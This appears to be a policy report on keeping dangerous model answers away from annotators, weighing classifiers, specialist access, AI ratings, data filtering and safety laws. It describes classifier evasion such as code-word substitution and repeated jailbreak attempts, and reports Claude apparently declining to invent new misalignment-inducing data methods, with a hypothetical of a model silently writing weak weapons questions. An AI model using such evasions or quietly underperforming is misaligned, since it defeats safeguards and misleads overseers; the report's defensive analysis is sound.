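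A smaller group also reduces the number of people who might misuse access. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse an unguarded model. A pool of 50,000 annotators would include five such people on average, and a pool of 50 specialists would include 0.005. Even if a malicious specialist were 20 times as likely to cause serious harm as a malicious annotator, the expected harm would be 50 times lower with the specialists.

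No published trial compares tiered annotation with open access, so the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's 2024 biology study shows that strict supervision is practical, at least for 25 experts over five hours. A small expert group can also be very productive. Anthropic's August risk report led thezvi to conclude that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, including the hackers in its bug bounty programme.

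Developers already give a few outside organisations deeper access than any annotator needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has started to give a METR team "employee-like access" to assess the company's risks. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators for the company. Anthropic chose this approach partly because publishing some of the information would help malicious actors. The same reasoning supports using a few known specialists for feedback on hazardous material, although evaluators assess a company's safety and don't produce thousands of ratings.

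Access tiers work only if the system enforces them. It failed to do so when the contractors' API key gave access to Mythos Preview. Models without safeguards should therefore run on a separate system that the ordinary platform cannot connect to.

The remaining risk comes from the specialists, who know enough to use a dangerous answer. A background check might not stop one who intends to misuse it. Having specialists work in pairs would help, because a malicious specialist would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. Developers could also limit each specialist to one stage of a process, or give each one questions about different agents, as OpenAI did in its study. Both measures make feedback slower and more expensive. Dividing the questions also makes the feedback worse, since a specialist who sees only one step may not notice that two harmless-looking answers are dangerous together.

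### Ratings from models instead of people

Developers have used models to replace some human ratings since 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method based on a list of written principles called a "constitution". In the first stage, a model answers harmful prompts, criticises its own answers against a principle and rewrites them, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, the model writes two answers and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer trains the reward model on these choices instead of human judgements about harm.

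The original method still relied partly on people. Human annotators supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and many of the harmful prompts came from crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study. Anthropic could reuse those prompts without exposing its models to more people, but it had them only because several hundred people had already talked to weakly protected models.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, break a policy into statements that a model can check separately. An answer might apologise briefly, lecture the user, or contain a forbidden detail. For each statement, a grading model estimates the probability f that it is true, and a weight w sets how much it counts:

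Total reward = helpfulness score + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose a detailed answer about a poison scores 2.0 for helpfulness and a short refusal scores 0.5. The grader is 90% sure that the detailed answer contains a forbidden detail, which has a weight of −3, so that answer's total falls to −0.7. The grader is certain that the refusal is brief and polite, which has a weight of +0.5, so the refusal's total rises to 1.0. Training then favours the refusal, although no person has compared the two answers.

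In OpenAI's tests, this method scored 97.1 on a measure that penalises both unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. This is good evidence that clear rules can beat inconsistent human ratings. However, the tests are from 2024 and did not focus on the borderline science questions that need specialists, where a rule against a forbidden detail helps only if the grader can detect that detail.

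AI judges also repeat their mistakes. A person who misunderstands a chemical procedure might spoil a few hundred ratings, but an AI judge that makes the same error could spoil millions. The judge that Jin and colleagues tested against chemical and biological specialists consistently overrated the usability of answers. Experts would still have to check a sample of the judge's ratings and correct for such errors.

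A model may also refuse the work. thezvi describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude was willing to improve known methods for making training data that causes misalignment, but not to invent new ones. Anthropic found out only three days later, when someone read the experiment's notebook. A model asked to write realistic weapons questions might similarly write weak ones without saying so, and a classifier trained on them would seem more effective than it was.

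### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the clearest example of a developer using models to produce hazardous training data. Anthropic's researchers wanted a classifier that could recognise requests for help with chemical weapons. To collect examples from annotators, they would have had to ask many people to write such requests and read the answers.

The researchers instead wrote a constitution that described harmful subjects, such as recipes for mustard gas, and permissible ones, such as recipes for mustard. Models then wrote large numbers of questions and answers in each category. To add variety, the researchers had models translate these examples into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.

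Contractors supplied harmless questions, which helped the classifiers recognise ordinary requests and reduced false alarms. This division of labour suits a large workforce because people are good at inventing varied everyday questions and need no dangerous material to do it.

The researchers trained two classifiers. The output classifier reads an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The input classifier checks the user's prompt for harmful requests and for tricks meant to get past the output classifier, such as an instruction to write the answer in code.

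In more than 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version, 183 human red-teamers failed to find a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The researchers then tested an improved version on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts.

| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
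| Successful jailbreak attempts | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary customer traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

The increase in refusals was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The attacks were artificial and the model is now old, so the success rates are weak evidence of how a skilled person would do against a current system.

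An annotator could also get past the classifier by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 4.4% chance of working, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. An annotator who sends prompts all day could easily make that many, so the classifier works much better alongside a log that records failed attempts.

Anthropic adapted the method for the biological classifiers it deployed in May 2025. According to Anthropic, the classifiers' constitution had three categories: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be legitimate but were relevant to the threat. The company also found that training a classifier on many model-written variations of a jailbreak greatly reduces the success of similar attacks and helps somewhat against different ones. One red-teamer's discovery can therefore replace many hours of work by other people with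 access to dangerous answers.

The next version, Perez and Sharma's system, uses much less compute. It reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. This matters if, for example, a user has told the model to replace chemical names with cake ingredients, because the reply alone would look like a recipe. Classifiers that need little compute screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to classifiers that need more. Some of the first-stage classifiers are linear probes, which are simple calculations on the model's internal activity.

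If the lightweight classifier uses 1% as much computing power as the heavier one and passes on 2% of exchanges, screening everything takes only 3% of the computing power needed to run the heavier one throughout. Perez and Sharma report a 40-fold reduction on the same comparison. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those from an unprotected model. Because screening takes so little computing power, a developer could hardly justify leaving annotators' exchanges unscreened to save it.

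People are still needed to help set the rules in a classifier's constitution. Before Anthropic later retrained Fable 5's classifier to allow more benign biology, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the revised constitution. They did not have to rate thousands of dangerous answers to do this.

Synthetic data shifts the risk from thousands of annotators to a few employees. Somebody still has to run a model that will write the harmful examples, and the finished dataset is itself dangerous. The classifiers provide only part of the missing feedback. They can block an answer that goes too far in helping a hospital technician, but they don't teach the model to write a better one.

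### Models without the dangerous knowledge

A developer could also give annotators a model that never learned the dangerous material. The main method is to remove relevant documents from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology. These models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and their general abilities did not suffer.

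The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with further training, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also cites work by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced knowledge of the filtered subject more in larger models. This is encouraging, but all these models are small compared with the ones annotators use.

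Resistance to retraining matters less for annotators than for people who download an open-weight model, because annotators can only type prompts. The more relevant weakness is that the *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. An annotator could paste in a scientific paper and ask for help understanding it, and the model could still reason about the text, though it would know less than an unfiltered one.

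Filtering is also hard to do thoroughly. Anthropic tried to keep transcripts of deceptive model behaviour out of its training data, but failed partly because other websites had copied the transcripts before the originals had markers that the filter could detect. According to thezvi, the examples Anthropic used to find similar text were also mostly computer code and left out most of the published transcripts. Biology is much harder to filter out because the same facts appear in textbooks, medical journals and news reports.

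Training a second large model just for annotators would be very expensive. One alternative is gradient routing, in which text on the dangerous subject changes only a set portion of the model's parameters during training. The developer can later delete that portion and keep the rest. As *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes, this produces two models: one with the dual-use ability, perhaps for trusted users, and one without.

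Shilov and colleagues tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), aiming to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method of making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. Their technique also worked better than filtering when some documents were mislabeled. Removing all of biology from a small model is a much cruder task than removing a few dangerous procedures from a frontier model, so it is too early to rely on this technique.

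Even a perfect reduced model would not help developers learn whether the full model withholds dangerous information. Suppose an annotator asks why a bacterial culture keeps dying. The full model knows the specific remedy and might reveal it, while the reduced model can offer only general advice. If a thousand annotators approve that advice, their ratings still don't show whether the full model would withhold the remedy, because the reduced model didn't know it.

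The ratings could also mislead the developer. It might see that the reduced model never gave a dangerous answer and conclude that its refusal training worked. If the developer then gave vaccine researchers the full model without a classifier, they would ask it borderline questions that nobody had tested it on.

This problem disappears if the developer releases the reduced model to everyone, since annotators would then be rating the same model that customers use. But legitimate scientists would also lose access to the removed knowledge. The mismatch hardly matters for other subjects. Feedback on a reduced model's tax advice, for example, probably also applies to the full version.

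### Comparing the options

| Option | Main evidence | Feedback lost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on by default, with named exemptions | Perez and Sharma's system refused 0.05% of customer traffic | Little overall, but mostly in hazardous subjects | Jailbreaks and wrongly granted exemptions |
| Separate logging, narrow credentials and later review | Zhang and colleagues' method flagged 94% of high-priority conversations | None | The annotator may already have the answer |
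| Unguarded models for a few specialists | Indirect, from OpenAI's supervised study and outside evaluators | Some variety and speed | A skilled insider |
| AI ratings and rule-based rewards | OpenAI's method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for human feedback | Judgements on cases the rules didn't foresee | The same mistake across millions of ratings |
| Classifiers trained on synthetic data | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | Guidance on how to write a better answer | Staff with access to the harmful examples |
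| Models without the knowledge | *Deep Ignorance* models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens | All feedback on how the full model handles the subject | Information pasted into the prompt, and gaps in the filter |

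## What do safety frameworks and laws require for annotator access?

AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Most of the rules are about either customers who misuse a product or thieves who steal a model's weights. They may not cover an annotator who asks dangerous questions on an unfiltered platform, because the annotator needs neither a customer account nor the weights. The texts mostly leave this gap, although Anthropic's 2025 rules had a category that would have fitted annotators reasonably well.

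### Security rules written for stolen weights

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both describe their security targets using five levels from RAND (2024), a US research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. It considered only "theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights" and excluded misuse of legitimate APIs. It focused on the weights because they contain the results of everything expensive about training, and because anyone with a copy can run the model without restrictions or monitoring.

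That scope probably includes an annotator who collects thousands of answers to train an imitation model, which is mimicry, but it does not include one who asks how to grow a pathogen.

Measures that protect weights also tend to be useless against a leaked answer, because an answer is so much smaller. RAND points out that frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. A long answer takes up about 5 kilobytes, one 200-millionth of a terabyte.

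Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report defines insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights. A "basic" insider has no access, while a "sophisticated" one has access or can request it. By this definition, an annotator is at most a basic insider. The security standard covers basic insiders, but only as people who might steal the weights.

Anthropic narrowed that standard in May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the reasoning that the threat from weapons came from large numbers of users reaching unguarded models, which was more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The filter gap began the same month. Anthropic had identified the right danger but overlooked one of the ways it could arise, although the models on the feedback platforms still refused some requests.

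### The 2025 rules for trusted users

Anthropic's deployment rules at the time required red-teaming to show that attackers could not consistently get dangerous help from "any generally accessible systems". A feedback platform is not generally accessible, so this test did not apply to it.

Another criterion, which fits annotator access much better, required Anthropic to show that other controls provided equivalent assurance if it gave trusted users a model with reduced safeguards. Examples of these controls were user vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and an incident response plan. For internal use and safety testing, an October 2024 revision similarly replaced intensive red-teaming with access controls and monitoring.

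Anthropic's policy called for access controls and monitoring whether it counted annotators as internal users, testers or trusted outsiders. With weak screening at many vendors and no alerts, the feedback platforms fell short on both. The failure was mainly in applying the rules, but the policy also didn't assign annotators to a category, and doing so might have made someone responsible for checking.

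It is less clear that Anthropic broke a commitment. For about nine of the eleven months, it worked under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not determined that the model needed the stricter safeguards, and described them as a precaution. It could therefore argue that the model did not require them on any platform.

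### Anthropic's current policy

The version in force since July 2026 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". This wording again covers customers and thieves, but a feedback platform is not obviously a product surface.

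Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its 2025 protections, including classifiers and access controls for trusted users exempt from the classifiers. The plan doesn't specify which systems the classifiers must cover.

Anthropic does mention contractors in its recommendations on automated research. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not do much more harm with the developer's models. Developers would have to account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces", a description that fits an unfiltered feedback platform almost exactly. They would also have to stop employees and contractors from getting around an internal usage policy.

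But the recommendation applies only once AI can replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic judged in August that its models could not yet replace its researchers, and thezvi agrees. A model could help an annotator make a known weapon long before AI reaches either threshold. Anthropic could address this by extending the recommendation to models that could help make weapons. It would still not be binding, since the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

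The current policy does better at exposing failures after they happen. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and describe noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards, including temporary ones. Its August account of the filter gap is the kind of disclosure this requires. The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked, so the review could easily miss a classifier that was not running.

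The exact wording of these policies may matter less than it seems. thezvi takes them seriously but no longer literally. On this view, a leading developer will act on an obvious danger that its thresholds miss, and will find a way around a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. That is plausible for the decision to release a model, which senior people debate, but less reassuring for a forgotten setting, because people can't use good judgement on a problem nobody has noticed.

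### Terms for vendors

Anthropic requires suppliers to follow a code of conduct covering legal compliance, labour and human rights, responsible sourcing, and data protection. Vendors that store, process or host its data or infrastructure must also maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. Anthropic's summary of these terms includes no standard for screening the people who talk to a model, although individual contracts may contain one.

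Anthropic has best practices for outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards. These seem to cover a data vendor whose red-teamers do this work, but not one whose annotators rate biology answers. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. Similar controls on feedback platforms would address the mistake that caused the filter gap.

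### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets requirements at two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before deploying it externally. At the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

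Annotators do much of their work during development, so the safeguards required for a High model depend on whether giving thousands of contractors access counts as external deployment. If it does, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse by annotators; otherwise, the framework's security controls are the main protection left.

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind protects a model's weights according to the model's capabilities and reviews the case for its safety before an external launch. The framework extends these reviews to large internal deployments, but only for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. As at Anthropic, the strictest rules for internal access concern automated research, while the rules on weapons apply mainly to the public product.

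### Whether annotator access counts as deployment

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so it is not surprising that the laws are also unclear about how to classify annotators.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, treats a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party, unless the primary purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. Annotation clearly serves that purpose, so giving annotators access probably doesn't count as deployment under the law, even if they are 50,000 people outside the company.

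Annotator access might count as internal use, which the law does not define. Large developers must explain in a published framework how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of those risks. The summaries are confidential. A summary based on Anthropic's February risk report would have left out the feedback platforms.

Large developers must also follow the framework they publish or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet these requirements. It covers hacking and CBRN threats, the protection of model weights, and the response to safety incidents. Leaving classifiers off an annotation platform would violate a framework that promises them on every use of a model, but probably not one that promises them only on released products.

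SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's February rating of "very low" was wrong, but the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The company itself corrected the rating, which is evidence of good faith. A regulator might still ask whether it was reasonable to publish a rating without checking a system with tens of thousands of users.

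The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers annotator access better. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter calls for appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life, including before release, so a developer would struggle to exclude annotation by calling it internal.

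The code's security measures still focus mainly on model weights. Its background checks cover only employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights or the systems that control them, which excludes most annotators.

### Reporting the filter gap

| Rule | Deadline | Events that count | Would the filter gap count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event | Serious harm to people, property or infrastructure, and serious security breaches | Probably not, without known harm |
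| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Injury or death after unauthorised access to weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some deception by models | No, without known harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Close to California's list after amendment | Probably not |

All three would probably have allowed Anthropic not to disclose the gap in April 2026. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it requires incident reports, but under that law a missing safeguard is an incident only if it leads to harm. The same applies to the case of the contractors with the API key, because they never accessed the weights. The EU code might treat that case as a serious security breach, which must be reported within five days.

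The code could still require some disclosure to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to think its safety justification no longer holds. That seems to apply if a main safeguard against biological misuse no longer covers tens of thousands of users, though the company would make that judgement first.

New York nearly adopted a rule that fits the filter gap. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 counted critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model as safety incidents if they clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The filter gap was such a failure, and Anthropic's upward revision of the February rating suggests that the risk had increased. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law, which has no such category.

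One argument for the narrower definition is that developers' safeguards often fail in small ways, and a state office that received a report of every failure might overlook the serious ones. A threshold could address this, for example by requiring a report whenever a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons is off for more than 1,000 people or for more than a week. With a 15-day deadline, California would then have learned of the gap by mid-May at the latest, three months before the public did.

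Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers publish a risk report at least every six months. But regular reports are not a substitute for finding problems. Anthropic's own February report omitted a problem because nobody had found it yet.

### Export rules and annotators abroad

US export controls cover information as well as goods. If a company gives controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the disclosure as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. Sending the same information to an annotator in Manila is an ordinary export. Either kind of export may require a licence, depending on the information and the country.

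An annotator who rates a model's answers doesn't receive a copy of its weights, but an answer might itself contain controlled information, such as how to produce a restricted item. Published information is generally exempt, including much of what a model learned from the web, but a model can also derive information that nobody has published. No official guidance appears to explain how the rules apply to annotators who see such information.

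The rules would be a poor screen against misuse even if they clearly applied. They sort people by nationality and immigration status, so they would let through an American who wanted to build a weapon and might lead a vendor to exclude thousands of harmless people abroad. A vendor can also get a worker's country wrong. If a tasker in Kenya works through a rented Canadian account, any controlled information goes to Kenya while the vendor's records show Canada.

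### Who can report a problem

Annotators are well placed to notice a missing classifier because they may see answers that the public product would block. But AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Anthropic's main reporting policy is "specifically written for Anthropic employees and Board members", though the policy also seems to cover research partners and evaluation organisations. It mentions vendors and contractors, but an annotator hired through a vendor may not know that the policy exists or that Anthropic is the client.

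The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and people can report anonymously through an outside service. In 2026, Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option would suit an annotator who had seen a worrying answer but didn't know whether it broke a rule.

Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Contractors are not on that list, and the contractors who spoke to Cox did so without permission.

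Whistleblower protection for annotators is uneven. California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions before passing the bill. US trade secret law protects anyone who confidentially reports a suspected violation of law to a government official or a lawyer. It doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist, and a missing classifier may not violate any law. EU rules are broader. They protect people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and they have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It is much less certain that they would protect an annotator in Nairobi who works for an American vendor.

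Annotators can contact Anthropic as members of the public, since the company accepts reports of safety problems from users and of security flaws from anyone. A single report can make a large difference, as the outside tip about the API key shows. But someone who discovers that a classifier is missing has usually just asked a dangerous question, and may fear that reporting the answer will look like admitting wrongdoing. Reporting would be easier if the feedback platform had a button that sent the exchange to the developer's safety staff, and if the developer promised not to penalise good-faith reports.
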